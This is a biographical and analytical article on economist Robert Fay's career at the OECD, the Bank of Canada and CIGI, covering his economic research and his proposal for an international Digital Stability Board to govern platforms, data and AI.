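# Robert Fay: from the Bank of Canada to digital economy research at CIGI

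## Career: the OECD, the Bank of Canada and CIGI

Robert (Bob) Fay is a Canadian economist whose work has moved from labour markets and forecasting to the governance of digital technology. He spent about ten years at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compares and advises on its member countries' policies, and then some fifteen years or more at the Bank of Canada, the country's central bank. He then joined the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, and ran its digital economy research until February 2024. He is best known in technology policy for proposing a Digital Stability Board, an international body for digital platforms, data and artificial intelligence (AI). He modelled it on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation across countries.

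Most of the dates up to 2013 come from one document, the Bank of Canada's staff profile of Fay. According to the profile, he was born in Toronto, holds a master's degree in economics from Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, and joined the Bank in 2001 after ten years as an OECD economist in Paris. He would therefore have started at the OECD in about 1991. The Bank does not give the year of his degree.

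Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the US-based Aspen Institute, says in an undated biography that Fay began his career at the OECD, where he worked on labour market issues and "country-specific analyses". These were probably the OECD's regular reviews of individual member economies. Aspen Digital also says he has experience in the public and private sectors, but every employer it names is a public body or a think tank.

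None of his biographies mentions a doctorate, which is not unusual for a central bank economist. The Bank of Canada's job advertisement *Economist, International economic analysis and near-term forecasting* (2026) requires a master's degree and some experience for an economist. For a senior economist, it requires either a PhD or a master's with at least four years of relevant work.

### Forecasting the Canadian economy, 2001 to 2010

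A central bank needs forecasters because its decisions take time to affect the economy. According to its *Annual Report 2005*, the Bank of Canada has one policy instrument, the target for the overnight interest rate (the rate on one-day loans between financial institutions), which it sets eight times a year on dates announced in advance. The Bank moves that rate to try to influence the pace of economic activity and, through it, inflation. Each decision depends on the state of the economy one to two years ahead, so the Bank needs estimates of where the economy stands now and where it is going.

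In 2001 that became Fay's job. He joined as principal researcher in the Current Analysis Division of the Research Department. An archived Bank of Canada description of the department, from 2006, has the division forecasting the Canadian economy over the next three to six months, with an eye to the components of total spending, to labour markets, to particular sectors and to inflation. Its staff also tracked the budget positions of the federal and provincial governments. The horizon is short compared with the one to two years that matter for the interest rate, and other divisions covered the rest. One ran the macroeconomic models behind the staff's economic projection, a key input to the rate decision. Another surveyed businesses from regional offices in Halifax, Montréal, Toronto, Calgary and Vancouver. (The boundaries between divisions may have looked a little different when Fay arrived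 five years earlier.)

He became a director in 2002. He was almost certainly not the head of the Research department, although the Bank's profile calls him "Director of that department". The Bank of Canada's *Senior Officers* (2006), which lists positions as of 31 January that year, shows Agathe Côté as head of Research, with the title of Chief. It does not include Fay among the department's senior officers, so "Director" was more likely a rank below that level.

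Fay's duties are clearer than his rank. He worked on short-term forecasting and on "structural issues in the Canadian economy", meaning the slow-moving features that determine how much an economy can produce and how it adjusts to shocks. In 2006, the Research Department's Structural Studies Division had projects on productivity growth, fiscal policy, and labour market and sectoral analysis. It is uncertain whether Fay ran that division, but its subjects overlap with his earlier work at the OECD and his published papers.

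This was his longest post at the Bank, lasting about eight years. The work was domestic, but in 2005 he was also guest editor of an issue of the *Bank of Canada Review*, the Bank's quarterly, on *Exchange Rates and the Canadian Economy*. An economist forecasting a trading economy like Canada's can hardly ignore the exchange rate, since it affects what exporters earn and what imports cost.

### The Governor's office and international analysis, 2010 to the late 2010s

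In 2010 Fay became Special Assistant to the Governor, serving as the Governor's chief of staff. He managed the flow of information the Governor needed, working with the Governing Council (the Governor and deputies, who decide interest rates), other senior managers and staff. The position already existed in January 2006, when Lorna Thomas held it, according to the same list of senior officers.

The Governor was Mark Carney, according to Aspen Digital, and Carney also chaired the FSB for part of this period. Fay stayed in the post until September 2013, so he must have spent his last few months under Stephen Poloz, who succeeded Carney that June. Fay's work for Carney could have led to his idea for the Digital Stability Board, which he later modelled on the FSB. However, the Bank's description of the job covers running the Governor's information and advice and doesn't mention whether Fay took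 part in FSB business.

In September 2013, after twelve years at the Bank, Fay moved to international work as deputy managing director of the International Economic Analysis Department. CIGI's 2019 author note on him covers that post and his later digital one but leaves out the Research Department.

The Bank of Canada studies foreign economies to inform its decisions at home. Its 2005 annual report noted, for example, that rising commodity prices had helped some Canadian industries and regions but had raised production costs and squeezed profit margins elsewhere. World markets set most of those prices, and the Bank has to set one interest rate for the whole country. According to the Bank's 2006 description of what it then called the International Department, staff analysed current and prospective developments in foreign countries, advised on global economic and financial issues (including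 those before organisations such as the International Monetary Fund), and studied international financial markets, especially exchange rates. One division projected the United States and Mexican economies every quarter, and another covered Asia and Europe.

The department still does this kind of work. The economist hired through the 2026 advertisement would forecast near-term activity in economies such as the euro area and China, and brief senior management or members of the Governing Council. The global trends listed for study now include AI as well as ageing.

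As deputy managing director, Fay assessed global developments and their implications for Canada. He also worked on what the Bank calls the international monetary system and global financial architecture, the arrangements by which countries manage currencies, lend to one another in crises and agree on rules for banks. The FSB is part of that architecture, so his work covered institutions of this type from 2013 on, whether or not he saw anything of the FSB from the Governor's office.

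### Digitalization at the Bank

In his last post at the Bank, Fay was a senior director overseeing work on the digitization of the Canadian economy and its implications, according to the author note to his 2019 essay on the Digital Stability Board. The note does not give dates for the post.

Two public statements by other Bank officials give a fair idea of what the Bank wanted to know. One is *At the Crossroads*, a speech that Carolyn Wilkins, then Senior Deputy Governor, gave to G7 officials in February 2018. She said staff were rethinking how to measure inflation as new pricing models spread, and studying how digitalization might affect labour markets and the transmission of monetary policy (the route by which a change in interest rates reaches spending and prices). They were also asking how a global digital marketplace changes the way domestic inflation arises. Fay was not among the three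 colleagues Wilkins thanked for help with the speech, so it is evidence of the Bank's agenda rather than of his own views.

The other statement, reproduced on openparliament.ca, is testimony to a parliamentary committee by the managing director of the Bank's Canadian economic analysis department. It deals with the apparent contradiction between online competition, which seems to push consumer prices down, and researchers' finding that firms' markups, the margin of price over cost, had been rising in Canada, the United States and elsewhere. Both can happen if technology cuts costs by more than firms cut prices. If the cost of making a product falls from $80 to $60 and its price falls from $100 to $90, the customer pays less but the markup doubles from 25 to 50 per cent. The official called the direct evidence on inflation mixed, but tending towards downward pressure overall. A staff paper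 from the year before had found a small negative effect on inflation.

Both officials also worried about market power. A firm with a large network of users collects data that a newcomer cannot match, and those data help keep the newcomer out. Wilkins put the combined market value of the five biggest technology companies at about US$3.5 trillion, almost a fifth the size of the US economy. She asked who should own user data and how firms should share them, and argued that authorities would need to cooperate internationally because so many digital services operate across borders.

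Wilkins said that central bankers have neither the mandate nor the tools to steer technological progress or the distribution of income directly. The official who appeared before the committee declined to discuss privacy because the Bank has no regulatory role there. CIGI, which Fay joined next, had no such limits on the subjects it could study.

### CIGI

CIGI is a public policy research institute that focuses on technology and international governance. In *The New Monetary Order*, a conference report by Samson and Arcelli (2024), CIGI describes itself as an "independent, non-partisan think tank" with peer-reviewed research and a global network of researchers. It has received support from the Government of Canada, the Government of Ontario and its founder, Jim Balsillie, a former co-chief executive of the company behind the BlackBerry phone. The description gives no amounts, so it doesn't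 show how much CIGI depends on each of them.

In July 2020, Aaron Shull, a managing director of CIGI, gave an economic argument for the institute's interest in data at the Canada School of Public Service's *The New Economy Series* (2020), an event for Canadian civil servants. He said that growth used to come mainly from tangible things such as plants and assembly lines, but that wealth in the emerging economy would come mainly from control over intellectual property and data. By July 2026, the programmes on CIGI's *Publications* page included global AI risks, military AI, digital assets and space governance.

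None of the biographies says when Fay joined CIGI. The Bank's profile lists among his work a note on the fall in oil prices between mid-2014 and early 2016, so he was presumably still at the Bank after that fall had ended. The 2019 essay cites a Facebook announcement of 17 September 2019, and by the time the essay appeared he was CIGI's director of global economy, responsible for research direction. He therefore moved between 2016 and the autumn of 2019, which leaves time for the digitalization post in between.

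A year later his title was Managing Director, Digital Economy. The earliest dated use of that title is on *The role of international policymaking and cooperation* (Fay, 2020), a statement he delivered to a United Nations expert group on the digital economy on 16 October 2020. CIGI has not explained whether the change from "global economy" to "digital economy" brought new duties or described work he was already doing. The 2019 essay was already about platforms and data, which suggests he was already doing the work.

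Fay and Shull, who was also general counsel, were managing directors under CIGI's president. Rohinton Medhora, a former president of CIGI (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, *Dr. Rohinton Medhora*), was one of Fay's main collaborators. Together they wrote *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies* (Fay and Medhora 2021), a policy brief for the G20's think-tank network. Paul Samson, who co-wrote the 2024 conference report, became president after Medhora.

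Aspen Digital describes Fay's job as leading a network of researchers on technology, trade, innovation and governance, including data governance and the future of work. He also served on a 2020–2021 committee that advised Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner on priorities for the following five years, according to the Global Solutions Initiative, a Berlin-based policy network. The credits of CIGI's *Rethinking Canada’s Competition Policy in a Digital Economy* still listed him as managing director in 2023.

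### His present role

Sources differ on Fay's current position. Tech Policy Press' *Bob Fay*, a contributor page at an American outlet on technology and democracy, lists him as a senior fellow at CIGI. Aspen Digital and the Global Solutions Initiative list him as managing director, as does ORF's *Bob Fay*, a page at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. All four pages are undated, and the Tech Policy Press and ORF pages were both online in April 2026, so the pages' ages don't show which title is current.

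The report by Samson and Arcelli on a conference in Rome on 21 November 2023, which CIGI published the following year, credits Fay as managing director of digital economy "until February 2024". Because this end date comes from his employer, it is stronger evidence than contributor pages that nobody has revised. Two of the pages with the old title are also visibly dated. The Global Solutions Initiative page lists him in the present tense as a member of the 2020–2021 committee, and the article by Fay on the ORF page is from February 2021.

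In July 2024, the staff directory for the Bank of Canada's *International Economic Analysis* department still listed Fay as deputy managing director, years after he had left. The same page also listed José Dorich, who had taken up a post with that title in August 2021.

Most likely, Fay gave up the managing director's post in February 2024 and has been a senior fellow since. No dated statement from 2026 confirms that he still is one, and CIGI has published no reason for the change. It is hard to tell from the title how he spends his time, because CIGI's senior fellows often have their main job elsewhere. For example, Teresa Scassa and Taylor Owen, who spoke at the July 2020 event, were professors at the University of Ottawa and McGill, and Angelo Federico Arcelli, Samson's co-author, is a partner at the consulting firm Oliver Wyman.

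## Research on labour markets, productivity and investment

Fay's economic papers are mostly reviews of other people's research and short analyses of current policy questions. The earliest, from his years at the OECD, is about programmes for unemployed people. The Bank of Canada's profile of him summarises six later publications, all co-authored, on productivity, the US labour market, oil prices, business investment and inflation targets. Five came out between February 2016 and May 2017, when he was second in command of the international department.

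### Programmes for unemployed people

Besides paying benefits, governments run programmes to get unemployed people back to work, such as training, job-search help and hiring subsidies. Economists call these active labour market policies. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Active Labour Market Policies*, Fay (1996) reviewed existing evaluations of individual programmes in OECD countries to find out which of them work and for whom. The paper updated a review that the OECD had published in 1993.

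His OECD colleague John Martin summarised the results two years later in *What Works Among Active Labour Market Policies* (1998). Martin credited "Bob Fay" with the update and combined it with six other sources, so the findings below are not Fay's alone.

Evaluators of training and job-search help usually compared participants' later earnings and employment with those of similar people who had not taken part. This comparison is not enough for hiring subsidies, because a subsidised worker may have taken a job that would have existed anyway. Evaluators therefore also estimated how many subsidised workers employers would have hired without the money (deadweight) and how many got jobs at someone else's expense (substitution and displacement). In Australia, Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands, deadweight and substitution together accounted for about 90 per cent of subsidised jobs, so every 100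 subsidised jobs raised total employment by about 10.

The table gives Martin's summary, with each programme's average share of OECD countries' spending on active policies in 1996.

| Programme | Share of spending | Appeared to help | Appeared not to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 27% | Women returning to work | Prime-age men and older workers with little education |
| Job-search help | Part of the 21% spent on running employment services | Most unemployed people, especially women and single parents | |
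| Public-sector job creation | 14% | Possibly the most severely disadvantaged | Most unemployed adults |
| Special youth measures | 12% | | Disadvantaged young people |
| Hiring subsidies | 11% | Long-term unemployed people, women returning to work | |

Job-search help was usually the cheapest programme and had the most consistent results, provided the authorities also checked that people were looking for work. Hiring subsidies helped recipients, but mainly by moving them ahead of other job seekers. Tight targeting could raise the net gain to 20 or 30 jobs, or more, for every 100 subsidised, but employers lost interest as the controls increased.

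Most of the rigorous studies followed people for no more than two years, and much of the evidence came from the United States and Canada. Nobody could explain why training worked for adult women and failed for young people. The research was therefore much more useful for deciding which programmes to cut than for designing good ones.

Martin also found that studies of whole economies gave conflicting results on whether active policies lower unemployment overall. Later evidence is somewhat more favourable. *Are active labour market policies effective in activating and integrating low-skilled individuals?*, a study of 31 advanced countries from 1985 to 2010, found that the policies matter at that level, but mostly through good management and implementation. Fay had examined how employment services are run in a 1997 paper, *Making the Public Employment Service More Effective through the Introduction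 of Market Signals*.

### Productivity and growth accounting

At the Bank of Canada, Fay and his Research Department colleague Richard Dion reviewed a much larger literature, on why output per hour worked grows faster in some countries and periods than in others. Their review, *Understanding Productivity* (Dion and Fay 2008), concentrated on Canadian studies, used foreign ones for comparison, and moved from whole economies to single firms.

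The standard tool in this field is growth accounting, which splits growth in output per hour into three parts:

growth in output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share of income × growth in labour quality) + residual

Labour quality here means workers' education and experience, with each type of worker weighted by pay. The simplest version leaves this term out. The residual is called total factor productivity, or TFP, and economists usually read it as a measure of efficiency and technical progress. Suppose capital receives a third of national income, capital per hour grows by 3 per cent a year and labour quality does not change. If output per hour grows by 2 per cent a year, capital accounts for one percentage point of that growth and the residual for the other.

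TFP is calculated as what remains after subtracting the other terms, so it includes any errors in them. Dion and Fay discussed these errors at length. If firms have market power, capital's share of income includes excess profits, so the method overstates capital's contribution and understates TFP. If large-scale production is more efficient, the bias runs the other way. After a recession, firms start using idle machines again, which looks like a jump in efficiency unless the statistics allow for it. The method also can't establish causes, because fast productivity growth raises profits and may itself encourage investment. Dion and Fay concluded that the broad results hold despite these problems, but with "significant margins of error".

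Citing Statistics Canada research, they reported that growth in Canada's output per hour fell from 3.1 per cent a year in 1996–2000 to 1.0 per cent in 2000–2006. Capital and labour quality both contributed less, but most of the slowdown was in the residual, TFP. The contribution of TFP rose in the United States over the same years.

Many researchers thought information and communications technology (ICT) explained the American lead, and Dion and Fay found the evidence strong but incomplete. One study of 527 large US firms found that computers earned ordinary returns over one year and up to five times as much over five to seven years, which fits the idea that firms need time to reorganise around new equipment. Canadian research similarly found that firms that bought ICT and reorganised work did better than firms that only bought the equipment. But results across countries were mixed, and one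 comparison of seven large economies found no extra returns.

OECD researchers had calculated that Canadian productivity would have grown one percentage point faster each year from 1995 to 2003 under the least restrictive regulation found in any member country. Dion and Fay advised "extra caution" about this estimate because it covered only part of the economy.

Later evidence supports their account of Canada. In *Interpreting Canada's Productivity Performance in the Past Decade*, Dion (2010) attributed the rise and fall in productivity growth around 2000 largely to the business cycle and the ICT boom and bust. He found that Canada's underlying productivity growth had stayed modest and that Canada had taken less advantage of ICT than the United States.

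### Slack in the US labour market

In mid-2016 the US unemployment rate was close to the NAIRU (non-accelerating-inflation rate of unemployment), the level at which economists expect inflation to start rising, but wages were rising only moderately. Fay and Ketcheson (2016), in *The US Labour Market*, asked whether the economy still had spare workers who were not reflected in the unemployment rate. Using official US data up to the second quarter of 2016, they compared other signs of this slack with their usual levels when unemployment is the same distance from the NAIRU.

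Two of these signs were unusually high. The share of unemployed people who had been looking for work for 27 weeks or more was about 10 percentage points above normal for that stage of the cycle, and the share of workers in part-time jobs who wanted full-time ones was about one point above. Fay and Ketcheson calculated that a return to 2007 levels would take about 600,000 people out of unemployment and 1.4 million out of unwanted part-time work. They counted the second group at half weight, since the average part-timer already worked 48 per cent of full-time hours. The total was equivalent to 1.3 million workers, or 0.8 per cent of the labour force, slightly more than the labour force had grown in 2015.

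Americans who were neither working nor looking for work were harder to assess. The participation rate (the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one) had fallen from 65.9 to 62.7 per cent since late 2007, a drop equal to 8.2 million people. When Fay and Ketcheson recalculated the rate using the population's 1990 age structure, about half of the fall disappeared. As a check, they looked at the reasons people gave in the main US household survey for not looking for work. Retirement accounted for 1.8 percentage points of the fall, again a little over half.

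Fay and Ketcheson gave two answers for the rest. Most of it came from disability and longer schooling, both of which had been rising since well before the crisis. If those people were not coming back, only the roughly 800,000 discouraged workers counted as slack. Between 1985 and 2007, though, age-adjusted participation tended to rise by half a point for each point that unemployment fell below the NAIRU. If that pattern still held, a very tight labour market could draw in 1.3 million people, in addition to the 1.3 million from the first calculation. They called this a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate and did not choose between the two answers.

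By April 2017, Bank staff judged that the US labour market was close to full employment, with both employment and average hours at trend (Brouillette, Gribbin, Ketcheson and colleagues, *A Canada-US Comparison of Labour Market Conditions*, 2017). This doesn't settle the earlier question, because an estimate of trend employment already includes a judgement about how many of the missing workers would return.

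Slack mattered to central banks because inflation in many advanced economies was below target. Fay and Hess (2016) surveyed ten central banks in *Monetary Policy Frameworks* as the Bank of Canada prepared to renew its own target. Since 2012 only Japan had changed the level of its target, from 1 to 2 per cent. The tools had changed much more, with several banks starting or expanding asset purchases and some cutting interest rates below zero.

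### The fall in oil prices, 2014 to 2016

Cheaper oil was one reason for the low inflation. Between mid-2014 and early 2016 the price fell by about 65 per cent, from US$110 a barrel to less than US$40. Many economists expected this to help the world economy. In *The Global Benefits of Low Oil Prices*, Fay, Guénette and Morel (2016) tried to explain why it apparently had not. They took an expected gain of about 1.2 per cent of world GDP from earlier research and compared it with data on trade, exchange rates, saving and interest rates.

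The expected effect of the fall in oil prices depends on its cause. Lower prices should be a benefit if producers are pumping more oil, but they are a sign of trouble if they result from a weak world economy. Fay and his co-authors attributed two-thirds of the fall to supply, based partly on a statistical model and partly on their own judgement.

The main benefit should have come through household spending. Cheaper petrol leaves people in oil-importing countries with more money for other things. Oil exporters lose income, but they tend to have financial reserves and so cut their spending by less than importers raise theirs, which should increase world spending.

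As expected, cheaper oil raised disposable income in the United States, by up to $500 a person, or about 1 per cent. But Americans seem to have thought the low prices were temporary, and they saved more than expected. In the euro area, people were still paying down debt. Oil companies cut investment almost at once, especially in US shale. The losses came before the gains, and Fay and colleagues judged that the transfer of income had left world GDP about the same or slightly lower.

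The International Monetary Fund had proposed another explanation. With interest rates already near zero, lower inflation would raise the real cost of borrowing and hold back demand. Fay and his co-authors gave this explanation little weight because they found that real interest rates in the advanced economies had not generally risen.

They argued instead that GDP figures missed part of the benefit. Households and governments that had saved the money were in better financial shape and could spend more later. This is plausible but hard to test, because they said only that the gains could appear "in coming years".

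### Weak business investment after the financial crisis

Business investment in the advanced economies was still weak long after the 2007–09 crisis. In *What Is Behind the Weakness in Global Investment?* (2016), Leboeuf and Fay attributed this mainly to firms' pessimism about future demand. They added measures of expected growth and of uncertainty about global demand to standard investment models for large advanced economies, which improved the fit considerably.

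A year later Fay returned to the question with Justin-Damien Guénette, Martin Leduc and Louis Morel, all then in the international department. *Why Is Global Business Investment So Weak?* (2017) covers 30 countries that produce 95 per cent of advanced-economy GDP. Only 17 of these countries report business investment separately, so the figures for the other 13 include government investment.

They began with an "accelerator" model, in which firms invest more when demand for their products grows. In quarterly data from 1994 to early 2016, one percentage point of extra growth in the rest of GDP was followed by 2.1 points of extra investment growth in the next quarter and 0.6 in the quarter after. This model explained about 46 per cent of the variation in investment growth. Adding credit conditions, economic uncertainty and energy prices raised the figure to 72 per cent and roughly halved the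 estimated effect of demand on the next quarter's investment growth.

With the larger model, Fay and colleagues linked the slowdown since 2014 mainly to the collapse in energy prices and to greater uncertainty. The uncertainty result is less secure because they tried several measures of uncertainty and found only one useful, which covers only the United States. Choosing a measure because it fits makes the fit look better than it would on new data.

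In the 2017 article, lower energy prices went with weaker investment even in countries that import their energy. Fay and his co-authors took this as a sign that energy prices mostly reflect world demand, but the earlier note on oil prices attributed two-thirds of the 2014–2016 fall to supply. Both can be right, since the article covers more than twenty years and the note covers one episode. But a relationship estimated mainly from swings in demand may be a poor guide to a fall caused mainly by supply.

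Fay and his co-authors expected investment to pick up as uncertainty faded and credit eased, but not to return to its pre-crisis growth rate, because populations were ageing and productivity was growing more slowly. Their Bank colleagues Barnett and Mendes (2017) put more weight on such lasting causes in *A structural interpretation of the recent weakness in business investment*. They argued that these causes could account for the weakness in Canada, which other studies had mostly blamed on the business cycle. Changes this slow are hard to detect in a model of quarterly movements like the one Fay and his co-authors used.

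Canada's record since then fits the more pessimistic view. Claire Fan, an economist at the Royal Bank of Canada, estimated that real business investment in the country was essentially unchanged since 2005 (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

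## The proposal for a Digital Stability Board

Fay proposed the Digital Stability Board (DSB) in a 2019 essay and developed it over several years in talks, interviews and a policy brief for the G20. The board would coordinate governments' rules and standards and watch for new risks. Fay did not ask for a treaty, and pointed out that the Financial Stability Board had operated without one.

### Platforms and banks

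CIGI published the essay in *Models for Platform Governance* (2019), a collection that came out around the time of a meeting of parliamentarians in Dublin that November. The Irish Times ran a shorter version, *Global tech could be regulated like global banks*, the week of the meeting.

Fay began with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a few banks had grown very large under light regulation and outsiders could not judge the risks in what they sold. Policy makers trusted self-interest and concern for reputation to restrain the banks. Fay saw the same pattern in Google, Facebook, Twitter and Amazon, a few huge firms whose methods outsiders could not inspect. He thought misuse of the information they collect could do so much harm that the financial crisis would "pale in comparison".

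He gave no estimate to support that. He named connected devices, 5G networks and digital identities as sources of systemic risk (the risk that one failure spreads through a whole system), but he did not explain how a failure would spread. Bank failures are known to spread through lending, because a bank that cannot pay its debts causes losses at the banks that lent to it.

Robert Gorwa, another contributor to the CIGI collection, objected to the common claim that platforms are unregulated. American and European laws deliberately limit their liability for what users post, and governments had also used informal codes of conduct for years. This qualifies Fay's argument more than it refutes it, because Fay wrote only that there was little regulation.

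His other complaint was that the firms operate globally under national rules. In an interview with The Science of Where Magazine, *Towards the Digital Stability Board for a digital Bretton Woods*, he warned of a digital version of tax havens, with companies moving to wherever privacy protection is weakest. Governments also divide their work among ministries, so a trade ministry can sign a deal on data flows that affects health, privacy and taxation.

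### The three data realms

In his October 2020 statement to the UN expert group, Fay divided the digital world into three "data realms". The United States favours open data flows, which in practice send data to American companies, and mostly lets platforms set their own terms. The European Union has no comparable companies and relies on regulation, above all its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). China keeps its data at home and uses it to build up its own large firms.

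Fay put roughly 2 billion people inside these realms and close to 6 billion, including Canadians, outside them. Countries outside have to live with decisions they did not make, such as the GDPR, which applies to companies anywhere that handle Europeans' personal data. Fay hoped the outsiders would act together, since their combined data are valuable. Their numbers alone would not give them much leverage, though, because the companies that collect the data are mostly inside the realms.

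### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G20 created the FSB out of the Financial Stability Forum, which Fay and Medhora called a "talk shop" because no country had to act on its recommendations. The new body got a broader mandate, a steering committee and a larger staff in Basel. Mark Carney chaired it from 2011, while Fay worked for him, but neither the 2019 essay nor the 2021 brief mentions Carney.

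The FSB's main decision-making body is its plenary, which had 73 representatives when Fay described it in 2019: 59 from 25 member jurisdictions, six from international financial institutions, and eight from standard-setting, regulatory and central bank bodies. The plenary works by consensus, and larger economies and financial centres get more seats, according to *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a later proposal from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank.

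The FSB assesses vulnerabilities in the financial system, develops policy to deal with them, and then monitors whether members carry the policy out. In April 2026, as part of its assessment work, it was gathering information from its members about the risk of cyber attacks using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In June, as part of its policy development, it asked for comments on 12 draft practices for financial institutions that use AI (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

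The practices are not binding, but in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, Freas, Werry and Simon (2026) expected them to influence supervisors. The FSB depends on this kind of influence. It cannot fine a bank, but its members include authorities that can make and enforce rules in their own jurisdictions, and the members review one another's progress.

### From the 2019 essay to the 2021 brief

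Jim Balsillie, CIGI's founder, called for a digital stability board before Fay did, in May 2019 testimony in Canada's parliament (reproduced on openparliament.ca). Like Fay, he compared it to the FSB. His audience included the International Grand Committee, a group of parliamentarians from several countries investigating social media companies, and he suggested that the 14 countries present could be the founding members.

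Fay's essay followed some months later. It uses the same name for the board and starts from the same committee, but does not mention Balsillie. Neither text shows who had the idea first, but Balsillie spoke for only a couple of minutes, and Fay worked out what the board would do.

He changed the plan considerably over the next two years. The table compares the essay's four objectives with the five in the brief he wrote with Medhora.

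| | 2019 essay | 2021 brief |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | Standards, regulations and policies on data, AI, social media content, competition and elections | The same areas, with disinformation named |
| Monitor | New developments, with advice on best practice | Whether countries and platforms follow the rules |
| Assess risks | Vulnerabilities, including effects on civil society | Vulnerabilities, using platforms' data and algorithms |
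| Innovate | Not an objective | Trials of new rules in "regulatory sandboxes" |
| Inform other bodies | Mainly the World Trade Organization | International bodies and national governments |
| Launch | International Grand Committee | G20 |
| Early work | A list of existing initiatives, and eventually a declaration on AI ethics | A working group on standards |

The brief leaves out the declaration on AI ethics that Fay wanted to model on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It proposes more practical measures instead. Reviewers would check platforms as well as countries, and the board might publish an annual report on digital risks, much as the International Monetary Fund does for the world economy.

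The most important change is the move from the Grand Committee to G20 leaders as sponsor. In October 2020 Fay was still presenting the Grand Committee as a "coalition of the willing". Its members are legislators, who can question executives and publish findings but cannot commit their governments. G20 leaders can commit theirs, and they had already created the FSB.

The G20 includes the United States, the European Union and China, whose dominance was one of Fay's reasons for wanting the board. Most countries outside these three realms are not members. Fay and Medhora do not say how the DSB's plenary would vote, but if it worked by consensus, as the FSB's does, any of the three could block a standard. In an interview with Gateway House, an Indian think tank, Fay suggested that India could use its coming G20 presidency to champion the board on behalf of countries outside the realms.

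### Why start with standards

In the same interview, Fay called the regulation of AI "chaotic" and said many companies liked that because it helped them escape scrutiny. He wanted global rules on privacy, who controls data and how people can move their data between services, and he thought standards were the way to get them. Standards are usually quicker to write than laws, countries can adopt them without a treaty, and legislators often refer to them later.

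Much of the proposal's detail comes from Michel Girard, a CIGI senior fellow who had spent nine years at the Standards Council of Canada. In his own essay for the CIGI collection, he cited a survey that found more than 200 organisations working on digital standards. No government had given any of them the job of coordinating the rest, and Girard suggested that the DSB could do it. He also wanted independent certification, so that customers would not have to take a company's word that it met a standard.

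In *Data Standards Task Force for Digital Cooperation*, Girard (2020) divided the data value chain into three parts. Organisations first collect data and grade their quality, then store and share them, and finally analyse them with algorithms. Each part needs its own standards. Labels should show the origin and quality of data, software interfaces should let one system read another's data, and algorithms should meet legal and ethical requirements.

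Girard proposed a separate task force for this, similar to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Fay and Medhora turned it into a working group of the DSB. This changed who would take part, because Girard had given up on worldwide agreement and wanted to begin with countries that shared similar values. He also wanted standards in much less than the usual two to three years. The 2021 brief proposes a plenary that meets annually, which would have to give the working group considerable freedom to work that quickly.

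### A hypothetical example: explaining an AI decision

Explainability means that people can find out why an AI system reached a particular result. Fay and Medhora list it among the subjects that need standards, but they do not show how any one standard would go through the whole process. The following example is invented.

Suppose online marketplaces use AI to suspend sellers suspected of fraud, and sellers in many countries complain that they cannot find out why they were suspended. A DSB group on risks asks the marketplaces for their suspension records and for access to test the software. It finds that the reasons sellers receive often have little to do with the actual decisions.

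The plenary asks the standards working group for a solution. Regulators, engineers, consumer groups and the marketplaces review existing standards, then draft a rule to cover what is missing. The rule requires a marketplace to give a suspended seller the main reasons within three days, and those reasons must be true. Testers can check this by changing the facts and running the case again. If a notice gives a mismatched address as the only reason, but the system still suspends the seller when the address matches, the notice fails.

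Each country then decides how to apply the standard and can keep its own definition of fraud. One puts the standard into law, another requires it of companies that sell to the government, and a third leaves it to voluntary certification. Later, reviewers from other member countries check how well it is working, test some notices themselves and report to the plenary, which reports to the G20.

The FSB is doing something similar in finance. Its 12 draft AI practices include explainability, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). A bank supervisor that agrees can raise the practice with the banks it already oversees, but a country without a supervisor for online marketplaces would have to pass a new law or rely on the companies' goodwill.

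### Do governments want the same thing?

Governments argue about how to regulate banks, but nearly all of them lose from a banking crisis. The problems Fay lists under digital stability, which he never defines in the essay or the brief, affect governments very differently. Most want to prevent large cyber attacks by criminals. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers about the effect of the most advanced AI models on cyber risk (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Governments are more divided over surveillance and political content, because some carry out practices that others want to stop.

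The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this case for AI. The leading democracies are unlikely to agree with China and Russia on standards for surveillance and censorship, and the major powers are competing for the technology's advantages. Fay's own account of the data realms supports the same conclusion, because each realm has set its rules to suit its own interests.

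Fay and Medhora replied that the FSB had also faced powerful opponents and had still delivered a vast programme of reform. That is a fair point, but the G20 set up the FSB during a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing was obvious. Fay also noted that some platforms had asked for common rules, which would cost them less to follow than many different ones. Platforms probably would support common technical standards, but they are much less likely to support rules that would reduce their market power.

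The Carnegie Endowment paper predicts a patchwork of institutions rather than a single body, because AI affects fields as different as aviation, health and nuclear power, and existing agencies know those fields. Fay and Medhora thought relying on existing bodies would leave the work piecemeal.

Fay, Medhora and Girard took part in an expert discussion summarised in CIGI's *Diagnosing the international governance issues created by the data-driven economy*. Participants were divided over whether to update old institutions or create new ones, and some doubted that new ones were possible. The summary nevertheless favoured the DSB as a body to take up many of the ideas discussed.

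### Getting data from the platforms

Fay and Medhora said the board could not assess risks without the platforms' data and algorithms. They expected the companies to resist, but argued that regulators already get this kind of access to banks and drug makers.

The comparison is right about regulators, but the FSB is not a regulator. When it wanted information about Mythos, it asked its members. A DSB could do the same if its members had legal powers over platforms. Britain's 2019 plan for an online safety regulator, for example, included the power to demand information about how algorithms select what users see. The board could combine what such regulators learned if their laws allowed them to share it. It would know much less about a company whose home government lacked such powers or did not want to use them.

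Bodies without a treaty can still put pressure on countries. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks then tend to do less business there. SCSP expects a similar effect for AI. But banks avoid listed countries because dealing with them is risky, whereas weak platform rules might attract companies to a country. Fay described this problem when he compared such places to tax havens.

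### Global rules and national democracy

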